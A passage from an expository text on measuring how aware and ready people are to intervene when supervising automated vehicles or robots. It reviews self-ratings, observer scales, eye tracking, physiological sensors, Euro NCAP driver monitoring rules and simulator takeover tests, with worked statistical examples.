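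Even the reliability of self-ratings is largely unknown. None of the 14 reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* reported evidence on the reliability of SART, despite its popularity. A self-rating for nursing students had a Cronbach's alpha of .76, but self-rated items can easily agree with each other because a confident person tends to rate herself highly on all of them, whether or not she is right.

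### Rating one's own readiness

Other researchers ask drivers how ready they are to take over, or how much spare capacity they have. In *A novel study on subjective driver readiness*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a simulator that prompted drivers to resume control while they were busy with different tasks. The researchers studied how the task affected drivers' sense of readiness and how that sense related to the takeover.

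In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers in a simulator, with light to heavy traffic and memory tasks of varying difficulty. The car gave a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash site. After each takeover, the drivers rated, from 1 to 5, three statements about how demanding it had been and five about how capable they had felt. Their perceived spare capacity was their average capability rating minus their average demand rating.

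When Liang and colleagues averaged the takeover times at each level of spare capacity, the averages fell almost on a straight line (r = −0.98):

average takeover time in seconds = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

This near-perfect line is little help in predicting any one takeover, because averaging removes the large differences between drivers who gave the same rating. Across the 479 single takeovers that Liang and colleagues analysed, their model based on spare capacity explained only 13% of the variation in takeover time. According to the line, a driver who rates her spare capacity two points higher will respond 0.66 seconds sooner, but the model's average error for a single takeover was 0.94 seconds.

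Drivers also gave the ratings after the takeover they were supposed to predict. The capability items were about what drivers had believed when they began to take over, but drivers answered them knowing how the takeover had gone. One item was "I responded to the takeover request promptly", and rating it is close to reporting the takeover time itself. Another was about how little time had been left, and a slow driver has less time left. At least part of the correlation therefore comes from drivers describing what they had just done. Liang and colleagues propose monitoring spare capacity in real time to adjust the time budget, but that would require a measure that predicts the takeover time beforehand.

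In the same data, thirteen driver characteristics, such as age, trust in the automation and an anxious style of taking over, explained 20% of the variation in perceived spare capacity, while traffic and the memory task explained 18%. Liang and colleagues suggest that anxious drivers may overestimate the demands on them and that trusting drivers may underestimate them. If so, two drivers with the same real capacity could give quite different ratings. But some of the characteristics may reflect real differences in ability, which ratings alone cannot separate from differences in temperament.

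A tester who wants a forecast has to ask before the takeover and include the scenario in the question. At the delivery desk, the tester could ask, "If one of your vehicles were heading for an obstacle now, how likely is it that you would stop it within 12 seconds?" This is better than "How ready are you?", which leaves out the time budget, on which readiness depends. Asking will make the operator check her map, so the tester has to ask at random times, mostly when nothing is about to happen, and stage the failures in other runs under similar conditions. Comparing the two sets of runs shows whether operators as a group overestimate themselves, but not whether one operator was right at one moment.

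### Where ratings are useful

Despite these faults, self-ratings are cheap and don't interrupt the work, and researchers have found them practical in fields including cybersecurity, automated driving and construction. Green and colleagues say well-tested ratings may be enough for a system that might affect awareness but was not designed to improve it. If the delivery company changes the map's colours, for example, a short form could show whether any operators now feel lost. That feeling is worth investigating even if they still answer probes correctly.

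Ratings also record confidence, which influences what people do. An operator who doubts her picture of the street has a reason to open vehicle 3's camera feed, ask a colleague or slow the vehicle down, while one who feels sure does not. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites an argument by Sethumadhavan that people need accurate judgements of their own awareness to monitor automation well and respond to its failures. On this view, an operator who is confident about the wrong things will direct her checking badly, and the tester has to compare her confidence with the facts to find this out.

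### Pairing confidence with a probe

In the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), operators mark statements about the situation true or false and say how sure they are of each answer. The tester scores the answers against the ground truth, as with any probe, and then checks whether confidence matches accuracy. In the invented example below, two operators at the delivery desk judge four statements 8 seconds into the roadworks scenario. They give their confidence as a percentage from 50 (a pure guess) to 100.

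| Statement | Truth | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 is waiting for help. | True | True, 95% | True, 95% |
| Vehicle 3 is moving faster than 3 m/s. | True | True, 90% | True, 80% |
| Vehicle 3 can complete its planned path. | False | True, 95% | True, 55% |
| If nobody intervenes, vehicle 3 will hit something within 10 seconds. | True | False, 90% | False, 60% |

Ana and Ben each get two of four answers right, so they would have the same ordinary probe score. Ana would probably rate herself higher than Ben would rate himself, since her average confidence is 92.5% and his is 72.5%. Both are overconfident, Ana by 42.5 percentage points and Ben by 22.5.

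Ana and Ben also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Ana is as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones. Ben's confidence averages 87.5% on his right answers and 57.5% on his wrong ones, so he has some idea of what he doesn't know. If he acts on his doubts, he will look at vehicle 3 next, perhaps in time to stop it. Ana will probably carry on helping vehicle 1.

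Four statements are far too few for a real assessment. Even with 20 independent answers, 60% of them correct, the 95% interval for accuracy extends about 21 percentage points either side of 60%, so an apparent overconfidence of 15 points could be chance. About half of the statements also need to be false, or an operator who tends to agree with everything will look well informed.

Asking for percentages avoids a problem with Crundall's five-point confidence ratings, where the size of the overconfidence depended on how the ratings were converted. Operators may find it unnatural to give a percentage in a hurry, so they need some practice first.

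Research on QUASA is limited. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that QUASA showed the expected difference in awareness in four of six studies, and that in one study its scores correlated with both SAGAT and CARS. In another study, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their QUASA answers, but their answers were less accurate. This would be expected if SART measures confidence, although a single study can't settle the matter.

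### Ratings by an observer

Observers are usually experts in the work who have learned to use a particular rating form. The form lists behaviours that should accompany good situation awareness, and the observer rates each one.

One well-known form is the Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS), developed to assess platoon leaders in urban combat exercises. A version for the delivery desk might include items on whether the operator checks all four vehicles regularly, warns colleagues of trouble ahead and asks for missing information. Someone would have to write these items from a new task analysis. Green and colleagues stress that the quality of each new version depends on that work, and that evidence from infantry exercises may not apply to it.

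The evidence from infantry is slight. In a study of 14 participants, SABARS ratings correlated positively with SAGAT scores. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and even then its size is very uncertain. If the observed correlation were 0.60, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.10 to 0.86, which includes both a negligible relationship between observer ratings and probe scores and a very strong one.

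Health care has many more observer scales. Most rate non-technical skills, which are those a surgeon or anaesthetist needs besides medical knowledge and manual skill. Awareness is one category, alongside others such as communication. Examples are Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) and the Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills system (ANTS). Reviewers judged that both cover the main aspects of awareness. It is less certain that the categories within each scale measure different things, and studies of NOTSS have produced inconsistent results on this.

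Researchers have also tended to validate one observer scale against another. For example, a scale for urological surgeons correlated strongly with NOTSS. Two observers using similar forms see a surgeon ask the same questions, so their ratings would agree even if the surgeon had misunderstood the answers. Comparing observer ratings with probe results would be a stricter test.

### Training raters and checking their agreement

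A tester can train raters by having them study the definition of each behaviour, then watch the same recordings and grade them independently. The raters then compare their grades with a set agreed by experts, discuss the differences and try again with new recordings. The recordings should include middling performances as well as good and poor ones, since the extremes are easy to recognise.

The tester also has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two raters watch 100 recordings and each judges awareness acceptable in 90 of them. They give the same verdict on 86. This looks impressive, but raters who handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the possible improvement on chance the raters achieved:

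κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters agree only slightly. Each rater judged awareness poor in ten recordings, but both did so in only three. The recordings rated poor matter most if a poor rating has consequences for the operator.

Raters tend to agree less about awareness than about other skills. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a review in which agreement on NOTSS was good for some categories but poor for awareness. In ANTS, awareness had the lowest agreement of any category. An observer can hear a surgeon give an instruction but can only guess whether the surgeon has understood the monitor. However, an observation schedule used in nursing had high agreement between raters.

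It is even harder for an observer to guess what someone is aware of when that person supervises automation alone. Much of what an observer knows about a surgical team's awareness comes from what its members tell each other. The operator at the delivery desk may look at the map for an hour without speaking, and according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, observer ratings are unworkable for people who work alone and without communicating. Asking her to think aloud would give the observer something to grade, but it would also give her a second task and might keep her more alert than usual.

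Knowing the scenario can also bias an observer's ratings. An observer who expects vehicle 3 to enter the closed lane may take a glance in its direction as a sign that the operator has noticed, and if the vehicle crashes, may decide that she looked inattentive all along. To check for this bias, the tester can show the recording to a second rater who knows the job but not the scenario, and stop it at 12 seconds, before the outcome is visible. If the two grades differ sharply, the first observer's knowledge of the scenario probably influenced the score.

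## Eye tracking, physiological signals and driver monitoring

Observers can only guess what a silent operator is aware of, but sensors can record where she looks and how her body responds many times a second without interrupting her work. This makes them attractive for studying people who supervise automation, because questions break up the long quiet periods that make the job hard. Researchers still have to infer awareness from the sensor signals, and they need another measure, such as probes, to check the inference.

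### What the sensors record

An eye tracker films the eyes and calculates the direction of gaze. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the fast jumps between fixations. From these, researchers calculate dwell time, the total time the eyes spend on a chosen area such as vehicle 3's picture, and gaze dispersion, how widely the gaze spreads. Other sensors record the heart, breathing and sweat on the skin, and electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

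| Signal | What researchers often take it to show | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations and dwell time | Attention to the object | Confusion, habit, a display with more to read |
| Gaze dispersion | Broad scanning, or distraction from the road | The layout of the road or the screens |
| Pupil size | Mental effort | Light |
| Blinks and eyelid closure | Drowsiness | Dry air, contact lenses |
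| Heart rate and its variability | Effort or stress | Movement, caffeine, fitness |
| EEG | Engagement or workload | Movements of the eyes and face |

Different studies may use the same signal to measure different things. In their overview of research on drivers' readiness, Gonçalves and colleagues list the spread of gaze position as a measure of both visual attention and workload, and pupil dilation as a measure of both workload and drowsiness. A tester therefore cannot determine from a wide pupil which of these has changed, let alone whether the driver has noticed a hazard.

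### From a glance to awareness

Suppose the eye tracker at the delivery desk records that the operator looked at vehicle 3's picture for 0.8 seconds, starting 5 seconds into the roadworks scenario. To conclude that she is aware of the danger and ready to act, the tester has to make four inferences, each of which can be wrong.

Eye-tracking recordings may be inaccurate. If the tracker is off by 1 degree and the screen is 70 centimetres away, it misplaces the supervisor's gaze by about 1.2 centimetres. That is accurate enough to show which vehicle's picture she looked at, but perhaps not whether she looked at traffic cones or at a parked car beside them.

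Even if her eyes rested on the cones, she may not have noticed them, since people can look straight at something while thinking about something else. She may also notice movement in vehicle 3's picture from the corner of her eye without ever looking at it directly. The driving instructors in Crundall's study may also have relied on peripheral vision when they glanced late at a parked van.

Noticing the cones is only level 1 of situation awareness. One operator can glance at them for 0.8 seconds and understand that the path on the map leads into the closed lane, while another glances for just as long and assumes that the vehicle will steer round them. A longer glance doesn't show that the operator understands either, because people look for a long time both at what they are studying carefully and at what they can't make sense of.

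Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, compared three displays projected in front of 18 young drivers. Drivers fixated most often on the display that showed the surrounding lanes and traffic in detail, and the researchers took this as a sign that it was more likely to reduce awareness. They may be right, since drivers looking at the display are not looking at the road. But a display that shows more traffic also gives drivers more to look at, and some of those fixations may have given them useful information. The number of fixations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

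The last inference, from awareness to readiness, can also fail. The operator who understood everything but needed 3 seconds to release vehicle 1 would have had perfect eye-tracking data and still sent her command too late.

These weaknesses matter less when eye tracking is used to show that an operator lacks awareness or readiness than when it is used to show that she has them. If she looks at neither vehicle 3's picture nor the map between 0 and 12 seconds, and nobody tells her about the cones, she has almost certainly missed them. Similarly, if her eyes are shut, she is not ready to intervene.

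### Which signals go with better awareness

*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, a systematic review by Zhang, Wachs, Yu and colleagues, covers 25 studies that recorded at least one physiological signal and also measured awareness directly. Eye tracking was the most common technique, and awareness scores correlated with the aspects of eye movement that people consciously control. The evidence on heart measures was mixed. The EEG findings were consistent, but there were too few studies for firm conclusions.

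The review accepted SAGAT, SPAM and SART as direct measures. SART includes ratings of demand, so a signal that tracks mental effort could correlate with it even if the signal were unrelated to what people knew. A correlation with answers to SAGAT or SPAM probes is better evidence that a signal reflects situation awareness.

### Predicting probe answers from six sensors

In a more ambitious experiment, Smith, Endsley and Clark tried to predict scores at all three levels of situation awareness (*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, 2025; published in a journal in April 2026). Tristan Endsley, the second author, is not the Mica Endsley who invented SAGAT.

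The 31 participants, aged 20 to 38, worked for 24 minutes on a simplified cockpit task that NASA designed for people who aren't pilots. They watched lights and dials, changed radio frequencies when they heard their own call sign, and kept fuel tanks within limits. They also monitored an autopilot and steered with a joystick when it failed. The researchers added causes that an attentive person could use to anticipate problems. For example, the autopilot disengaged after both flight computers had failed in succession. Some effects followed their cause within 5 seconds, others after 12 to 15.

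The simulation froze 12 times at irregular intervals, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn from a bank of 91. For example, they had to say whether a certain pump was on (level 1), whether the fuel in a tank was rising (level 2), and whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds (level 3). Participants earned money for correct answers.

The researchers adjusted the scores for difficulty. If 80% of participants got a question right, a correct answer added 0.2 points and a wrong one subtracted 0.8. Because a score based on six yes-or-no answers is very noisy, they then averaged each score with those from the freezes before and after it. This left 300 scores for each level.

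Meanwhile, participants wore six sensors: EEG electrodes, eye-tracking glasses, a heart monitor, a breathing belt, skin electrodes on one foot, and a device that uses light to estimate blood oxygen in the front of the brain. A program selected the signal features that best predicted the scores and combined those features in a linear equation.

Smith and colleagues judged the equations on scores that they had held back. Their measure, Q², compares the prediction errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

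Q² = 1 − Σ(actual score − predicted score)² / Σ(actual score − average score)²

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means worse.

| Signals used | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, in one equation | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, one equation per sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
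| EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EEG only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The signals did contain some information about the scores. The researchers shuffled the scores 50 times, so that each was paired with the wrong recording, and rebuilt the equations each time. None of the equations built from shuffled scores predicted as well as those built from the real scores.

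The predictions were still rough. A Q² of 0.36 means the typical error (the root mean square) was only 20% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. For the best result, 0.48, it was 28% smaller. That result is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose EEG and eye tracking after seeing which sensors had done best on the same people. Smith and colleagues write that the information may not yet be useful for intervening while an operator is working.

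The results for comprehension are the least settled, with a Q² of 0.00, 0.16 or 0.29 depending on how the sensors were combined. These signals can't yet reliably measure whether an operator understands what she sees.

The equations are also hard to interpret. In the perception equation, a larger average pupil size over the whole trial raised the predicted score, while a larger pupil size in the last 20 seconds lowered it. This may reflect a real pattern in how effort rises and falls, but testers cannot reduce it to a simple rule such as "wide pupils mean good awareness".

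### New data from the same people

Smith and colleagues divided the data into five parts, each with some scores from every participant, and predicted each part from the other four. The equations were therefore tested on new scores from the same people whose other scores had been used to fit them. An equation can do well on such a test partly because it reflects stable differences between those people. If participants with large pupils happened to be good at the task, for instance, pupil size would help to predict their held-back scores but might be useless for predicting anyone else's.

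The averaging makes the test even easier. The score for the fifth freeze combines freezes 4, 5 and 6, and the score for the sixth combines freezes 5, 6 and 7. If only one of these scores was held back, the equation had already been fitted to two-thirds of the answers used to calculate it. The shuffled scores don't rule out either problem unless the shuffling kept each person's scores together.

While building the equations, Smith and colleagues checked them by leaving out one participant at a time, and discarded those that fitted the data much better than they predicted the data left out. But the published accuracy comes from the five-part test, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a new operator. The researchers suggest that each person may need a separately fitted model. A new operator at the delivery desk would then have to sit through a series of freezes before the sensors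 could replace the freezes, and perhaps another series whenever the job changed.

### Awareness labelled good or poor

In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested their model on new people, using a simpler idea of awareness. Participants pressed on the chest of a training mannequin while a headset displayed the depth and speed of their compressions over the scene. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed through its shirt or to vomit. The headset blocked the participant's view as soon as they reacted, or after 5 seconds if they did nothing, and the researchers asked what had happened and what the participant planned to do.

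Awareness counted as good if the participant noticed the incident, understood it, and made a sensible decision that matched what they did. The researchers labelled awareness good in 36 of 60 incidents, across 30 participants, and poor in the other 24. In just five of the poor cases, the participant noticed the incident but then failed to understand it or respond sensibly. The label therefore mostly reflects whether people noticed the incident, which is level 1 of situation awareness.

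In the 21 seconds before an incident, people who later showed good awareness made longer and faster eye movements and spent less of their time looking at the projected graphics. A model trained on such patterns classified awareness as good or poor with 83.0% accuracy, using 7 seconds of eye data from people outside its training data. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 76.4%, and always predicting good awareness would have been correct about 58% of the time.

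The accuracy is uncertain because each of the 60 incidents supplied many overlapping 7-second windows. Even if the incidents were independent, the margin of error would be nearly 10 percentage points either way. The study also can't be ranked directly against that of Smith and colleagues, who attempted a graded score at three levels but did not report testing it on new people.

A model like this would raise many false alarms in ordinary supervision. The published averages imply that it caught about 84% of the windows with poor awareness and wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. If an operator's awareness is poor 5% of the time, then out of 1,000 windows the model would correctly flag 42 of the 50 poor ones and wrongly flag about 150 of the 950 good ones. Nearly four in five alerts would be false, and the operator would probably learn to ignore them.

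The labels also have problems. Qu and colleagues planned a third incident, in which a virtual ambulance arrived with its siren on. Only one of the 36 people they recruited tried to locate it, and most took the siren for the end of the trial, so the researchers dropped the incident. They also considered a stricter label that required correct answers to all the questions, but preferred the more lenient one, partly because it correlated significantly with SART (0.26) and the stricter one did not (0.15). Agreement with SART is weak support for that choice, because SART is a self-rating and self-ratings are a poor match for what people know.

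The researchers also had to leave pupil size out of the model. About 15% of the readings were implausibly small, possibly because people move so much during compressions. A seated supervisor would give cleaner data, but a signal that can be measured well in a quiet laboratory may not be measured reliably elsewhere.

### Readiness scores learned from opinions

Driver monitoring systems use cameras in the car to track the driver's eyes, head and sometimes hands. Many measure only how long the driver looks away. More advanced systems combine these measurements into a readiness score, which requires examples of both ready and unready drivers.

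In *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) used human raters to assess drivers' readiness to take over. They filmed 11 drivers in a Tesla that steered itself on Californian freeways, and cut the film into 260 clips of 30 seconds. Some drivers watched the road, while others drank, talked or used a phone. Five people familiar with the car's automation rated each driver's readiness from 1 to 5 for every 2 seconds of video. All five rated 20 of the clips, and two of them rated each of the rest.

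Some raters were stricter than others, so Deo and Trivedi converted the ratings to a common scale. They then averaged the ratings and interpolated between the rated moments to produce the Observable Readiness Index. They trained a neural network to estimate the index from the previous 2 seconds of gaze, posture, hand and foot activity. Its average error was 0.449 points on the five-point scale.

The raters agreed fairly well. After the conversion, the reliability of a single rating was 0.58, and that of the average of five ratings was 0.87. Where only two people had rated a clip, it was 0.77. But the raters could agree and still be wrong, because readiness depends on the scenario and they saw only the driver's body and feet, not the road ahead. A driver with her hands on the wheel and her eyes forward would get a high rating whether the road was empty or a car had stopped in front of her.

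The network thus learned to predict what raters would think of a driver. In *Safe Control Transitions*, Greer, Deo and colleagues instead tried to determine whether the driver would cope. They used recordings of more than 100 people on a test track in Iowa, who texted, counted coins or did other tasks while a Tesla drove at 30 miles per hour. The car then signalled them to take over and switched off its automation at the same moment. Greer and colleagues measured how much the car's speed changed and how far it strayed from the middle of the lane over the next 5 seconds.

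Drivers with a higher readiness index beforehand strayed less and changed speed less, but the correlations were very slight, and the researchers call the link inconclusive. This may be partly due to the outcome measure. Some drivers braked to a halt, which counts as a large change of speed even though it may have been safe. The study doesn't show that the index is worthless, but the most important test is whether it predicts how well people then drive, and that hasn't yet been shown.

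The same paper reports that, with the best camera position, software correctly identified where the right hand was (on the wheel or in the lap, for example) 90% of the time and where the left hand was 79% of the time. Estimates of the index were worse when the researchers used both gaze and hand data than when they used gaze alone. They suspect that the hand data were too inaccurate to help or that the cameras had a poor view of the hands.

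Researchers outside driving have made the same choice. In *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander's Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid*, Chang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 11 videos of students giving a mannequin an overdose treatment delivered by drone. Two experts rated the students' perception, comprehension and projection from 1 to 5 in each 30-second clip. The researchers interpolated linearly between ratings and reset awareness to zero at the start of each new stage of the task, so even a student who had been thinking ahead would be scored as having no awareness at that point. They describe the model's aim as emulating the experts' assessment.

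Using opinions as ground truth is practical because testers can't make hundreds of drivers take over suddenly in real traffic, whereas anyone can rate a video. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) still lists the lack of a clear and objective ground truth as an unsolved problem. It describes one system that predicted readiness with 79% accuracy in a simulator with 81 people. In simulators, researchers can also label drivers by how their takeovers went, which ties the score to an outcome.

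### What Euro NCAP rewards

Car makers in Europe have a commercial reason to install driver monitoring, because it earns points in the voluntary safety ratings of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP). According to *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article by the road-safety organisation ETSC, the ratings have had four parts since the start of 2026, including one called Safe Driving. Alerts for drowsiness and distraction used to earn two points, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*, and driver monitoring can now earn up to 25.

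Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) contains the rules for driver monitoring. It took effect in January 2026 and reached version 1.2 in July. Smart Eye, a company that sells driver monitoring systems, explains that a system has to track both brief glances away from the road and distractions that last several seconds. It also has to detect a phone held in the driver's lap or in front of their face.

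The car maker declares how long a driver's gaze must be off the road before the system classes it as a long distraction. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories measure this time from video recorded at 25 or more frames per second, which is enough to time a glance to within about 0.04 seconds. Euro NCAP also drives each car on real roads, and it may withhold or withdraw the points if it finds that drivers have serious difficulty accepting the monitoring. This gives car makers a reason to avoid frequent false alarms. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Protocol*, which covers systems that help with highway driving, also includes driver monitoring.

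Timing glances is a sensible basis for a rule because a laboratory can check it and a driver who looks at a phone for several seconds cannot see what is happening ahead. But a limit on glances only covers the first steps from signal to awareness, so a system can meet the rule in full and still give no warning about a driver who looks straight ahead and takes in nothing. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that drivers can be distracted without taking their eyes off the road, for instance when their minds wander. In the versions they reviewed, from 2022 and 2023, Euro NCAP still listed the assessment of drivers' cognitive state as a future milestone.

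### Eyes on the hazard, and a crash

Drivers can also look at a hazard, see it and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers.

The drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes without trouble, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not deal with it, so the driver had to. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. The car could also remind them to pay attention.

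The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be from about 18% to 38%, and even 18% is far too high for a system that relies on the driver as its backup.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, drivers seem to have assumed that it would handle the obstacle, and did not understand that they had to act. The researchers conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need for action, not just on looking at the threat or holding the wheel. Explicit instructions had not been enough to give drivers that understanding.

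*Automation Expectation Mismatch* is strong evidence against treating eyes on the road and hands on the wheel as proof of readiness, because all 21 drivers would have passed a gaze check just before they crashed. Gaze is still relevant, since a driver who was reading a message could not have seen the obstacle.

Reminders may make gaze a poorer measure of whether drivers are following the traffic, because they may train drivers to keep their eyes forward. A driver who looks up to stop a warning sound has the same eye record as one who looks up because she has noticed brake lights.

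At the delivery desk, limits on glances would not flag an operator who watches vehicle 3's picture from the first cone to the crash. To find the problem, a tester has to combine the eye record with a prediction test. If the operator has looked at the cones and still predicts that the vehicle will go round them, she needs to learn how the vehicle finds its lane, and a reminder to watch the screen would not help.

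## Tests of taking over when the system asks

In a takeover test, the automated system prompts a person to take over and the tester records what they do next. The tester observes the intervention directly instead of inferring it from where the person looked or what they predicted. Most of this research is on conditionally automated cars (Level 3 on the industry's scale), in which the driver may read or watch a film until the car sends a takeover request.

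### One takeover, step by step

The trial below follows a standard simulator test from *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022). A car steers itself along a three-lane motorway at 100 km/h. For about 45 seconds, the driver plays a search game on a low screen in the centre console, picking out the one circle that is slightly larger than the rest. Then the car asks her to take over. At that moment, four striped beacons appear across her lane, 221 metres ahead, and another car appears in the next lane, 20 metres behind her and travelling at 113 km/h. The driver's reactions in the table are invented.

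| Time after the request | Event (illustrative) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | She looks up from the game to the road. | Gaze reaction time |
| 1.5 s | Her hands reach the wheel. | Hands-on time |
| 1.9 s | She checks the mirror and sees the other car. | Mirror reaction time |
| 2.8 s | She brakes, which switches the automation off. | Takeover time |
| 5.8 s | The other car has passed, and she steers into the next lane. | Steering reaction time |
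| 6.8 s | She leaves her old lane at 22 m/s, 50 m before the beacons. | Time to collision, 2.3 s |
| 9.1 s | She passes the beacons. | Outcome: no crash |

Takeover time usually runs from the request to the first input that takes control from the automation. In Schömig and colleagues' simulator, that input could be the brake, the accelerator, a button or a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees. Putting hands on the wheel did not count. Drivers often braked even when the road behind them was clear, probably because braking was the easiest way to switch the system off. Braking therefore doesn't show that the driver saw a reason to slow down.

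Takeover time also depends on the controls. On the delivery desk's slow console, it includes the 3 seconds the operator needs to release vehicle 1, however alert she is.

Schömig and colleagues give a time budget of 8 seconds, counted up to the collision. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who brakes at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so she has to start braking within about 6.2 seconds to avoid it. Two studies can report the same time budget but count to different points, so this is worth checking.

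### Why a fast reaction can be a bad one

Suppose another driver in the same trial swerves into the next lane after 2.0 seconds without checking the mirror. Her takeover time is 0.8 seconds shorter, but the car behind is only 13 metres away and closing at 3.6 metres per second. If neither driver changes speed or steers away, it will hit her 3.5 seconds later.

Testers therefore measure the quality of a takeover as well as its speed. A common measure is the smallest time to collision during the manoeuvre:

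time to collision = gap / closing speed

Schömig and colleagues count any time to collision under 1 second as a near-crash. For a car approaching fixed beacons at 100 km/h, that is a gap of less than 28 metres. They also record the strongest braking and sideways acceleration, how much the car wanders in its lane in the 10 seconds after it passes the obstacle, and whether it collides with the obstacle or the car behind.

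None of these fully measures the quality of a takeover. Hard braking may show that the driver reacted late, or that she correctly made room for the other car. A wide margin to the beacons doesn't show a good takeover if she gained it by cutting in front of somebody. Crash counts are the easiest to interpret, but crashes are rare enough that a small study may not have any.

When Schömig and colleagues cut the time budget from 8 to 5.5 seconds, drivers reacted faster and more forcefully, mostly by braking, but hit the obstacle more often. They looked in the mirror no sooner than drivers who had 8 seconds, so their first action tended to come before they could have taken in the scene. Judging the two versions by takeover time alone would therefore have favored the more dangerous one. The comparison is between two groups of 20 people, and the traffic behind also moved at different speeds, but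 these limitations do not easily explain the change in the order of events.

### People who never respond

A driver who never takes over has no takeover time, so the average excludes her. In the invented example below, 20 drivers use each of two designs for the takeover request.

| In control within | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 3 s | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 4 s | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
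| 5 s | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 8 s | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| **Average takeover time** | **2.5 s** | **3.0 s** |

Six of the drivers using design A never responded. Leaving them out of the response times makes design A look half a second faster than design B. A response curve avoids this mistake because it plots the percentage of all drivers who are in control by each moment, counting non-responders in the total. Design A's curve levels off at 70%, while design B's reaches 100%.

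A tester who needs a single number can count each non-responder as having taken the full 8 seconds. The averages then become 4.15 seconds for design A and 3.0 for design B. This still makes design A look better than it is, because its six non-responders would have needed more than 8 seconds, by an unknown amount.

Data from drivers whose trials end early for some other reason need to be analyzed differently. If the simulator crashes after 3 seconds, the tester knows only that the driver had not responded by then. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, can use that partial information without counting the driver as a failure or excluding her data.

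### A standard test with twelve takeovers

Researchers have mostly invented their own scenarios and side tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. The PADA-AD test (perception, awareness, decision and action in automated driving), funded by a research association of the German car industry, is an attempt at a common method.

The test takes about 15 minutes and consists of 12 stretches of motorway, each 2 kilometres long and with a takeover request. In eight, the driver has to change lanes to avoid the beacons. These eight vary in whether she must go left or right, cross one lane or two, and brake for a car behind. In the other four, her lane is clear and she should stay in it, so drivers can't simply learn to swerve at every request.

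The beacons and the other car appear only when the request sounds, so no driver can spot them early and all drivers have the same time to respond. This also removes a difference between drivers that matters in real cars, where someone who glances up now and then may see the roadworks coming.

The tester averages each measure of speed and quality over the eight stretches with an obstacle, counts crashes and near-crashes, and compares one design of the car's displays or warnings with another. Drivers also rate how critical each situation felt on a scale from 0 to 10. Schömig and colleagues suggest at least ten drivers for each design and describe five studies they ran while developing the test.

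| Drivers | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | An urgent and a soft request tone | Slower reactions with the soft tone, then harder braking and steering |
| 10 | The same tones, with an improved test course | Again slower reactions with the soft tone |
| 20 | With and without a light in the mirror that warned of traffic behind | Faster takeovers with the light when there was traffic, but no difference in quality |
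| 20 | The same light, with a time budget of 5.5 s | Reactions no faster with the light, but fewer collisions with the car behind |
| 30 | Partial automation without a takeover request, with and without other warnings | No significant differences |

These studies are reasonable evidence that the test can distinguish a good warning from a poor one. The six participants in the first study worked at the institute that developed the test, but the second study found the same pattern in people from outside the institute. None of the five studies compared scores in the simulator with takeovers on a road, or checked whether the same driver would get a similar score on another day.

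Ten drivers are also too few to show that a design is safe. Even if nobody crashes in their 80 takeovers with an obstacle, the true crash rate could be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests, because eight takeovers by one person are not independent. Schömig and colleagues intend the test for comparing designs during development, not for final approval.

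### What 129 studies found about speed

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. It included only studies that measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It left out studies in which the obstacle was visible before the request, because the driver could have been responding to either.

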